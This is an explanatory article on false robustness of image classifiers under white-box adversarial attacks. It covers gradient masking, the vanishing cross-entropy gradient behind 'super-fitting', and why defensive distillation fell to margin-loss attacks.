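# False robustness under white-box attack: super-fitting, defences fitted to an attack, and attacks fitted to a model

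## What a white-box attack measures, and what can be overfitted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer to it. In the standard illustration, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from this puzzle. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such inputs for every network they studied. Many defences have followed, and researchers usually test them with white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights and may compute anything that follows from them.

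A network may withstand a white-box attack because it makes no errors near the test images, or because the attack searched badly and missed them. In the second case the network's robustness is false, meaning that its measured robustness is well above its true robustness. Conversely, an attack may succeed only because of some peculiarity of the network it is tested on.

### Budgets, scores and losses

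To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to this list, and the perturbation budget ε limits the change to any single number, written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should ignore any change smaller than one level, since the file discards such differences. Work on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, mostly uses ε = 8/255, which is eight levels up or down and still hard to see. No such measure matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but a fixed budget means every defence is tested under the same limit.

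The network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $y$ is the true class, the cross-entropy (CE) loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and the margin loss is

$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, and most attacks reuse it. The margin has a more direct meaning because, ignoring ties, it is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

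The perturbation with the higher cross-entropy (CE) loss is not always the one that causes an error. Suppose a network with three classes gives the true class a logit of 4 and the others 2 and 0. The true class then has a probability of 0.87, the CE loss is 0.14 and the margin is −2. One perturbation changes the logits to 3, 3.2 and 0, which raises the CE loss to 0.82 and the margin to +0.2, so the network makes an error. Another changes them to 1, 0.9 and 0.9, which raises the CE loss to 1.03, but the margin is −0.1 and the answer is still right. Of these two perturbations, an attack that maximises the CE loss would choose the harmless one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) asks that a loss be "consistent", so that a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy does not meet this requirement here. When Carlini and Wagner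 compared seven objectives in their own attack, cross-entropy did worst and a version of the margin did best.

### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

Training adjusts the weights of a network to lower the loss. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, with what they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

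$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every number in the image by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If a network output responds to each of them with a slope of 0.01, changing them all by 8/255 so that the effects add up moves the output by nearly 1, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the network were linear, no perturbation within the budget could do more damage. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 against a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

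Deep networks curve, so a step that starts in a good direction can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

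The projection Π clips every number to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts at a random point inside the budget and may restart from other random points. PGD-10 takes ten steps.

PGD still leaves its user to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a weak network look strong. To take those choices out of the evaluator's hands, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

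- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a rule that halves the step size when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, on a margin divided by a difference between logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged.
- Targeted FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that carries the image into a chosen wrong class.
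- Square Attack uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes, reads the scores that come back, and keeps whatever helps.

Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the average, over the test inputs, of the worst case within the budget. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$,

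$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation also counts as a failure, since δ = 0 lies within any budget.

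Nobody can compute the minimum by trying every perturbation. Each of the 3,072 numbers can move up to eight levels up or down, which gives 17 options per number and about 10<sup>3,780</sup> candidate images around a single photograph. An attack examines only a tiny fraction of them, however long it runs, and returns one perturbation, δ<sub>A</sub>. The minimum over all perturbations cannot exceed the value at any one of them, so $\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_A)=y_i]$ is at least as large as the true term for every image. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least $R(f)$, and a weak attack makes it too high.

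Carlini and Wagner say the alternative is to prove a lower bound mathematically, which is sound but much harder. Occasionally an attack and a proof give bounds that are close together. One network in Croce and Hein's comparison, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, had a reported robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and a formal proof guaranteed 93.32%. The true value therefore lies between those last two figures, and the reported one was more than two points too high. Most defences have no proven lower bound, so readers have only the upper bound given by attacks.

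Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Combining attacks can lower this bound but never raise it, as long as an image counts as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, attack A finds errors on 400 and attack B on 300. Separately, they give bounds of 60% and 70%. If 150 of the images are common to both, the attacks together break 400 + 300 − 150 = 550 images, so at most 45% are robust, which is 15 points below the bound from attack A alone.

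AutoAttack scores in this way, and one of the defences in Croce and Hein's tables shows how much this can change the result. The paper that proposed the defence reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The four attacks, in the order listed above, left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, and together they left 18.50%. FAB's 79.28% is the same as the network's accuracy on clean images, because FAB did not succeed on any of them. An evaluator who used only FAB would have reported that the network lost no accuracy under attack.

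Mądry and colleagues thought that PGD might come close to being a sufficient test of robustness on its own. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on the gradient of the loss would find significantly worse points, though they admitted that isolated ones might exist. AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network under attack only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which fits the conjecture fairly well. The conjecture has not held up well in general, however. Their experiments covered ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD's adversarial images, and other defences can shape the loss differently.

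### Gradient masking

When a white-box attack overstates a model's robustness, the usual reason is that the gradient no longer leads the attack to errors that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) illustrates it with a diagram in which real robustness moves the boundary between two classes farther from the image, while masking leaves the boundary in place and changes the direction of the gradient. An attack that follows the gradient then misses a nearby error.

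Some defences cause this by the way they are built. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts them into those that make the gradient incorrect or non-existent, those that randomise it, and those that make it explode or vanish. Such defences were common early on. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

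A defence's measured robustness is suspect if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, if a larger budget doesn't lower accuracy, or if an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero, since the attacker can then turn every picture into the same grey square. Gomes ran such checks on a range of networks. Under PGD with an unlimited budget, a defence named Adversarial Interpolation still got 4% of its images right, which should be impossible, and at 8/255 its accuracy fell from 73.5% under PGD to 39% under AutoAttack. Another defence, Feature Scatter, did better on these checks. Its accuracy fell as the budget grew and reached zero when the budget was unlimited, and at 8/255 the gradient-free attack beat PGD by only half a point. AutoAttack still cut its accuracy from 67.5% to 39%. This fits the warning in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*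 (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) that passing the usual checks does not rule out false robustness.

### What a success proves

A failed attack, then, does not by itself prove that a network has no errors, because an attack can also fail when the errors are well hidden. A successful attack produces a specific image that anyone can feed to the network to confirm that it gets the wrong label. The finding holds even if the attacker tried 100,000 starting points, tuned the step size for that one image or wrote a loss function that would be useless anywhere else, because robust accuracy depends only on whether an error exists within the budget.

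The attack's success still has to be verified with routine checks. The perturbation must stay within the budget, and an image file must be able to store the perturbed image exactly. Carlini and Wagner searched over continuous values, rounded each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255, and counted a success only if it survived the rounding. Earlier work had mostly skipped this step, which did little harm when the perturbations were large, but some of Carlini and Wagner's were so small that rounding could undo them. The evaluator must also run the whole defended system, including any step that cleans the image before it reaches the network.

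One condition is that the model must be fixed and deterministic. If a defence adds fresh noise at every run, the same image may be misclassified once and classified correctly the next nine times, so an attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds may have found only noise that happened to cause an error. Because errors in such defences are probabilistic, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 evaluations at each step of APGD, a technique known as expectation over transformation, and reported mean accuracies over five runs.

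### Fitted to what?

People who say that an evaluation "overfitted" may mean that the defence was fitted to the attack or that the attack was fitted to the model. In the first case, the defence's measured robustness depends on some feature of the attack used to train or test it, which one can check by running a different attack on the same network. In the second, the attack's success does not carry over to another network, random draw or evaluator, which one can check by keeping the attack and changing what it runs against.

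A defence can become fitted to an attack unintentionally. Adversarial training, the most common defence, runs an attack during training and adjusts the network to lower its loss on the images the attack returns. The loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because the network changes so that this particular attack returns images that are easy to classify. Gomes notes that other researchers have likened the latter to reward hacking, in which a learning system meets its stated objective without achieving what the objective was meant to achieve.

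Fitting an attack to the model, by contrast, is not a fault in a white-box test, because the attacker is meant to use the weights. It becomes a fault only when someone draws a wider conclusion from the attack's success. How wide that conclusion is depends on what they mean by "generalise".

Generalisation can mean that the attack works on other inputs. PGD makes a new perturbation for each image, so the success rate has to carry over, rather than any particular perturbation. A robust accuracy of 45% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone. If the attacker also tuned the settings on those images, the errors found are still real, but the attack's success rate on new images may be lower.

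An attack can generalise to other random draws, which matters for any defence that uses noise, or to a retrained copy, a network of the same design with different starting weights or different data. Szegedy and colleagues ran a strict test of the second kind on MNIST, using two networks of identical layout trained on separate halves of the data. Test images perturbed until one network got all of them wrong produced an error rate of only 5.9% on the other, against 2.1% for unaltered images. When they increased the average perturbation from 0.062 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%. They concluded that adversarial examples are not merely a product of overfitting to one model. The results for larger perturbations support this, but at the minimum size most of the errors were specific to the attacked network.

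When an attack is carried over to a network of a different design, the result also depends on whether one reuses the finished image or the method that made it. The image may fail on the new network even though the method, run again with that network's weights, succeeds at once. The same distinction matters for other defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, and report that no single strategy would have sufficed for all of them.

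Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "super-fitting" in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*. The term refers to a training state, far beyond ordinary overfitting, in which the logits lie so far apart that the gradient of the CE loss vanishes. They trained on clean images and used no attack. Using the term for a defence fitted to an attack, or for an attack fitted to a model, changes its meaning.

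## Super-fitting: a network on which cross-entropy attacks lose their gradient

Most people stop training a classifier once its accuracy on images outside the training set stops improving, because a network trained for longer starts to memorise its training images. Yang and colleagues trained two networks far past that point, using clean CIFAR-10 images, the CE loss and no defence. One, which they call MiddleCNN, has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The other is ResNet-18, a larger standard design. They give the maximum training length as both 30,000 iterations and 30,000 epochs, or passes through the whole training set. The second figure fits better with the few days that ResNet-18 needed on one graphics card.

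They then attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. MiddleCNN classified 88.97% of the clean images correctly and 83.72% under attack. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 83.85% to 68.75%. For comparison, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, includes one normally trained network, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. The best defence in an early edition of the leaderboard scored 65.87% under attack, using a much larger network, adversarial training and extra data.

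Yang and colleagues first explained their result by suggesting that a network that overfits clean images still underfits adversarial ones, and that enough further training makes it fit both, which is why they called it super-fitting. Oddly, both accuracy and CE loss on the attacked images rose as training went on. To find out why, they averaged MiddleCNN's logits over the test images of each class. The true class had a far higher logit than the rest, and most of the other logits were well below zero.

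Logits this far apart would explain the rising loss. If a network gets an image wrong by 100 logits, the CE loss on that image is about 100. If it gets 16% of the images wrong by that much, they add 16 to the average loss, even though the other 84% are right. The logits also suggest a different explanation for the accuracy, which Yang and colleagues set out to prove: the attack fails because it gets no gradient. In that case the network, which never saw adversarial images in training, need not have learned anything about them.

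### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

To find out how to change the pixels, PGD first works out how the loss depends on the logits. The CE loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to the true-class logit and 0 with respect to the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. Together,

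$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y).$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the true-class term equals minus the sum of all the wrong-class terms. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Each wrong class contributes to the cross-entropy gradient the gradient of the difference between its logit and the true class's, weighted by the probability the network gives that wrong class. When the network is almost certain of the true class, all these weights are almost zero.

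Yang and colleagues let every wrong logit go to minus infinity, which sends all these weights, and therefore the gradient, to zero. They accept that no real logit reaches minus infinity, but point out that a computer rounds $e^{z_k}$ to zero once $z_k$ is low enough. Whether the gradient vanishes depends on the gap between the true logit and the highest wrong one, not on how far the wrong logits lie below zero, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 120 and 0 give the same gradient as logits of 0 and −120.

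The argument depends on the rounding. In exact arithmetic, the weights could be tiny but would not be zero at any finite gap, so a wide gap would not hinder PGD. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which is the same for a slope of 0.000000001 as for a slope of 1.

### Gaps of 5, 20 and 120 in 32-bit arithmetic

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> apart, so the computer stores 1.00000001 as 1. Numbers near zero are much closer together, and the smallest positive one is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−45</sup>. The computer can therefore store a very small number on its own but lose it when adding it to 1.

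Suppose one wrong class has a logit that is $g$ lower than the true class's, and the other classes' logits are too low to matter. Then $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the wrong class has probability $1 - p_y$.

With a gap of 5, $e^{-5}$ is 0.0067. The two derivatives are −0.0067 and +0.0067, and rounding does no harm.

With a gap of 20, $e^{-20}$ is 2.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. The computer rounds 1 + 2.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> to 1, so $p_y$ is exactly 1 and the true-class derivative is 0. The wrong-class derivative stays nonzero, so the attack's gradient still points toward raising the wrong logit but no longer toward lowering the true one.

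With a gap of 120, $e^{-120}$ is 7.7 × 10<sup>−53</sup>, which is too small for the format to represent, so both derivatives are computed as 0 and the attack has no gradient to follow.

| Logit gap | CE loss, true class | CE loss, wrong class | Margin loss, true class | Margin loss, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0067 | +0.0067 | −1 | +1 |
| 20 | 0 | +2.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | −1 | +1 |
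| 120 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The true-class derivative rounds to zero at gaps of about 17 or more. The wrong-class derivative rounds to zero at a gap between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats the very smallest numbers. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, report that the whole gradient becomes zero at a gap of 16.64 for 16-bit numbers, 103.28 for 32-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit.

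The computed gradient becomes inaccurate well before it reaches zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) bound the gradient's relative error by the precision of the number format, 2<sup>−23</sup> for 32 bits, divided by the true size of the leading gradient term. That term shrinks roughly as $e^{-g}$ as the gap $g$ grows. If the margin has a slope of 1, the bound on the error is 2% at a gap of 12, 39% at a gap of 15 and more than 100% at a gap of 16.

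The margin loss avoids these problems because it is the difference between two logits. Its derivatives with respect to those logits are +1 and −1 however wide the gap, and it contains no exponential that could round to zero. The attacker still has to backpropagate from the logits to the pixels, and the gradient can become misleading there in other ways, but super-fitting stops a CE attack earlier, at the logits.

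### MUCS, a shortcut that trains on the margin

The vanishing gradient also slows down training, because training follows the CE loss too. Once the network classifies an image with a wide gap, the CE loss gives it very little reason to widen the gap further. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a different training objective, which they call MUCS, for minimising unrelated categories' scores:

$$\text{minimise}\ (z_s - z_y),$$

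where $s$ is the wrong class with the highest logit. With MUCS, MiddleCNN needed 500 iterations instead of 30,000, and its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 83.45% to 85.83%. ResNet-18 needed 3,000 instead of 30,000 and rose from 69.72% to 84.21%. Accuracy on clean images fell by one or two points in both cases, so for their main experiments they minimised the sum of the CE loss and the MUCS term.

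The MUCS term is the margin loss. Its gradient stays the same size however wide the gap already is, so it widens the gap quickly, and an attacker who maximises the same expression has the same advantage. Yang and colleagues trained their networks with this loss, which works where CE stalls, but attacked them only with CE.

One of the MUCS results cannot be a correct measure of robustness. ResNet-18 scored 84.21% under attack but only 82.65% on clean images, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Either the two figures come from different images, or the attack led the network to correctly classify some images that it had originally got wrong. In both cases, counting every clean error as an error under attack would have given a robust accuracy of at most 82.65%.

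### What the attacks returned

Yang and colleagues first compared super-fitting with defensive distillation, an older defence that also works on the gradient, under two weak attacks, FGSM and 20-step PGD without the random start. The super-fitted networks scored exactly as well under both attacks as on clean images. A vanished gradient would produce this result, because an attack that starts at the original image and computes a gradient of zero returns that image unchanged. PGD with a random start would return the image plus random noise, and most networks classify images with noise this small well.

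For the main comparison, they took 1,280 random test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. They trained MiddleCNN on each dataset and ran three attacks at ε = 8/255, all with the CE loss: PGD with 100 steps, APGD with 100 steps, and a version of Adaptive Auto Attack (A³).

| Data set | Clean | PGD-100 | APGD-100 | A³ with CE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 86.56% | 84.33% | 78.59% |
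| CIFAR-100 | 59.21% | 55.19% | 52.32% | 41.71% |

These were the highest accuracies under attack in the paper's comparison with about 50 published defences. MiddleCNN takes up 20 megabytes, while the largest of the others takes up 1,295.

A³ lowered accuracy the most. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a faster replacement for AutoAttack. On nearly 50 defences, it gave slightly lower accuracies than AutoAttack with about a tenth of the iterations. A³ attacks each image in several rounds. In each round, it gives every class a weight between −1 and 1, moves the image to change the weighted sum of the logits as much as possible, and then runs PGD from there. After the first round, it biases the weights towards those that led to errors on other images, and it gradually drops the images that appear hardest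 to attack.

Yang and colleagues replaced A³'s margin loss with CE and left out the learning of weights from earlier rounds, which they say gains little. They kept the first stage of each round, which uses the logits without the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish on a super-fitted network. That gradient gives little guidance towards an error, since the random weights may push the true class up as easily as down. Even so, the modified attack broke 10% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, and 30% of the CIFAR-100 images. PGD with the same loss had broken under 1% and 7% of them. The extra rounds may have helped, but the most likely reason for the difference is that A³ could move the image before it needed the CE gradient. The errors it found are real and lie within the same budget that PGD had searched.

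### Does super-fitting resist every CE attack?

Yang and colleagues say that super-fitting in theory resists "any existing (even future)" white-box attack based on CE. Their proof shows that the computed derivative of the CE loss is zero when the gap is wide enough. It does not use ε or the pixels, so it does not rule out a misclassified image within the budget. Multiplying the weights and biases of any network's last layer by 1,000 would make every gap a thousand times wider without changing any image's label. The proof would then apply to most images, even if the network had no robustness at all.

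The claim is too broad even for CE attacks. The derivation assumes that the attacker raises the CE loss of the true class. Many attackers instead pick a wrong class $t$ and lower $-\log p_t$, which is also a CE loss. By the same calculation, its derivative is $p_t - 1$ with respect to the target's logit and $p_y$ with respect to the true one. At a gap of 120, these come to −1 and +1, so the attack raises the target's logit and lowers the true one at full strength, as it would with the margin loss. Yu and colleagues analyse targeted attacks separately because, until such an attack succeeds, the size of its gradient depends on the difference between the top class's probability and the target's, which is close to 1 on a super-fitted network.

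An attacker who prefers to keep the untargeted loss can switch to 64-bit numbers, which can represent $e^{-120}$ and so restore the wrong-class derivative. The derivative's small size does not matter because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Yu and Xu found that higher precision only postpones the failure and makes the attack much slower, and a network trained with MUCS might have gaps too wide even for 64 bits. But a defence against future attacks should not depend on the attacker's number format. Other attackers shrink the logits before computing the CE loss, which also restores the gradient.

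The paper's claim can reasonably be defended. The paper limits it to CE attacks in both the title and the conclusion. It also states that the Carlini and Wagner attack and AutoAttack use other losses, and that its experiments replaced the margin loss in A³. It defines robustness as accuracy under attack, and by that definition the reported figures do measure robustness. Many attacks use the true-class CE loss by default, and someone who ran one of them against MiddleCNN and tried nothing else would have had almost no success. Super-fitting is also much simpler than most defences because it needs no adversarial examples in training.

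None of this protects the network against a white-box attacker who uses another loss. Yang and colleagues cite AutoAttack but ran only its APGD component, with the cross-entropy loss. They did not try a gradient-free attack, which the rounding would not have affected. The high accuracy therefore depends on the attacks using the cross-entropy gradient. In this sense the defence is fitted to the attack, although its training involved no attacks.

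### The same baselines on RobustBench

RobustBench has AutoAttack results for many of the other defences that Yang and colleagues list, so comparing the two sets of figures gives some idea of how much the choice of loss matters. The table below shows both sets for CIFAR-10, in percentages.

| Defence | Clean, as printed | Clean, leaderboard | PGD-100 with CE, as printed | A³ with CE, as printed | AutoAttack, leaderboard |
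|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 88.99 | 90.84 | 80.76 | 69.29 | 1.35 |
| Neural level sets | 84.60 | 81.30 | 71.25 | 76.71 | 40.22 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 85.51 | 90.25 | 63.51 | 75.23 | 36.45 |
| Feature Scatter | 84.92 | 89.98 | 62.29 | 72.34 | 36.64 |
| Fast adversarial training | 86.74 | 83.34 | 69.41 | 47.26 | 43.21 |
| TRADES | 86.95 | 84.92 | 63.25 | 57.57 | 53.08 |
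| ULAT (largest model, extra data) | 87.30 | 91.10 | 61.84 | 67.96 | 65.87 |

The clean accuracies, which involve no attack or loss, differ between the printed table and the leaderboard. Feature Scatter's is five points lower in the table, and ULAT's is nearly four points lower. Sampling is unlikely to explain these differences, because a sample of 1,280 images has a standard error of about one point at this level of accuracy.

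Some PGD figures are off by even more. Yang and colleagues report 69.41% for fast adversarial training under PGD-100 with the CE loss. Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD with the same loss on the same defence and got 45.75%. Yu and Xu's attack had a better step-size schedule and momentum, but these should not make a 24-point difference on an adversarially trained network.

Many of the printed clean, PGD and APGD figures are also close to the average of the defence's own result and the results in the rows above it. The super-fitted network is first in the table, with 87.32% on clean images, and manifold regularisation is second, with 88.99%. The leaderboard gives manifold regularisation 90.84%, and the average of that and 87.32% is 89.08%. If the PGD figures are such averages too, fast adversarial training, which is third, would have its own accuracy of 46.7%, close to what Yu and Xu measured.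 Whatever the reason for the pattern, these three columns cannot be used to rank the other defences. Averaging would not change the first row, so the super-fitted network's own figures may well be correct.

The A³ column doesn't follow this pattern and is more informative. Apart from the super-fitted network, the highest accuracies in it belong to neural level sets, adversarial interpolation, Feature Scatter and manifold regularisation, all between 69% and 77%. AutoAttack reduces all four to about 40% or less. ULAT comes next at 67.96% and loses only two points under AutoAttack. All four baselines that scored above 68% in this column were therefore falsely robust, and the super-fitted network scores higher than any of them, at 78.59%.

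Liu and colleagues ran the original A³ on the same four defences. It left manifold regularisation with 0.89% accuracy, adversarial interpolation with 36.21%, Feature Scatter with 36.31% and neural level sets with 39.83%, whereas the modified version had left each of them with at least 69%. The change of loss may not explain the whole difference, because Yang and colleagues also simplified the choice of starting points. Starting points mattered for manifold regularisation. Liu and colleagues used the margin loss for every attack they compared, yet plain PGD left that network with 52.77%, while PGD started from random logit directions left it with 19.73%. So even a margin-loss attack can miss most of the errors on some networks, and a single failed run of one would not have shown that the super-fitted network was robust either.

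### Neural level sets, the closest case with a test

No published study seems to have tested a super-fitted network with a margin loss, so the judgement that its robustness is mostly false is still an inference. The best evidence for it comes from neural level sets, a 2019 defence whose logits are also extremely far apart. On CIFAR-10, Yu and Xu measured gaps in the thousands between its two highest logits, most of them far beyond the point at which a 32-bit cross-entropy gradient becomes zero.

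They attacked this network with 100 steps of PGD and changed only the loss. Its accuracy was 79.12% with CE, close to its 81.30% on clean images, but 40.07% with the margin loss. For TRADES, an adversarially trained network with gaps between about 2 and 10, the same change lowered accuracy only from 55.21% to 53.94%. On YOPO, another adversarially trained network, CE was the stronger attack, leaving accuracy at 46.05%, compared with 47.02% for the margin loss. Among these three networks, the choice of loss made a large difference only where the gaps were wide enough for the gradient to vanish.

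MiddleCNN would probably do worse than neural level sets under such an attack. Neural level sets kept about 40% accuracy under every strong attack reported here, so their training evidently produced some real robustness. Super-fitting trains only on clean images, as did the ordinary network that scored 0.00% on RobustBench. The MUCS term pushes the logits apart but doesn't limit how fast they change as pixel values change, so a small change to the image could still close a wide gap between them. Thousands of extra passes through the data may move the class boundaries away from the images in some way that nobody has measured. If so, accuracy would stay high when PGD runs on the margin loss from several starting points. Testing this would require little more than replacing the loss in the attack that Yang and colleagues already ran.

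## Defensive distillation and rescaled logits: the same failure put to the test

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016, six years before super-fitting. It too produced very large logits and defeated the attacks of its day. Distillation was originally a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. A trained network, the teacher, labels each training image with its full list of probabilities, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one, and a second network trains on these soft labels. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and aims for robustness instead. As Carlini and Wagner explain it, training on soft labels was supposed to stop the second network from overfitting its training images, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. Yang and colleagues later hoped to gain robustness through extreme overfitting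 instead.

### How distillation enlarges the logits

The method adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With logits of 6, 4 and 1, the top class has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.34 at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train the teacher with the softmax at temperature T.
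2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Dividing by T during training makes the logits grow. The cross-entropy (CE) loss pushes the probability of the right class towards 1, and if the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual to reach the same probability. In the last step the division stops, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and got an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

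In the original evaluation on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

### Why the older attacks failed

At temperature 1, the distilled network gave the wrong classes probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounded them, and the gradient of the CE loss, to zero. The same rounding stops CE attacks on a super-fitted network. Here it made L-BFGS, the search method that Szegedy and colleagues had used, stop without making progress. Carlini and Wagner got L-BFGS working again without changing the network, by replacing the attack's CE loss with a margin between logits. They add that the attack would also work if it divided the logits by T before the softmax.

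The attack has to compute the margin from the logits, before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner also tried a margin between probabilities on an ordinary MNIST network, aiming each image at a randomly chosen wrong class. Attacks using that margin succeeded on 44% to 74% of the images, depending on how they kept pixel values in range, while attacks using the margin between logits succeeded on all of them.

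The original evaluation used JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most favour the target class. On ordinary networks, the attack used the gradients of the logits. For the distilled networks, Papernot and colleagues switched to the gradients of the softmax outputs, as they confirmed when Carlini and Wagner asked them. The evaluation therefore tested the defence against a version of JSMA that rounding disables.

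The logit version of JSMA also fails on distilled networks, but for a different reason. It gives every logit the same importance, so it may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15. Carlini and Wagner think larger logits make this worse, but scale alone cannot be the cause, because multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves JSMA's ranking of the pixels unchanged. The distilled network must also differ from the ordinary one in how its logits respond to each pixel.

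FGSM is another exception. Its gradients were almost always zero at first, as expected, but dividing the logits by T did not restore the attack, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. FGSM was already weak on the undistilled MNIST network, where it reached a randomly chosen class for only 42% of images, even with a free choice of step size.

### What the new attacks found

Carlini and Wagner distilled networks at T = 100 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with three methods they had designed, all based on the margin between logits. Each attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image into a chosen wrong class. The first measures the size of the change by the number of pixels changed, the second by the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the third by the largest change to any single pixel value. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, against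 both distilled and undistilled networks.

That figure is less informative than the size of the change, because the attacks had no perturbation budget and a success counted however large the change was. The table gives the average sizes for a randomly chosen target class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data set and measure | Undistilled | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
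| MNIST, Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
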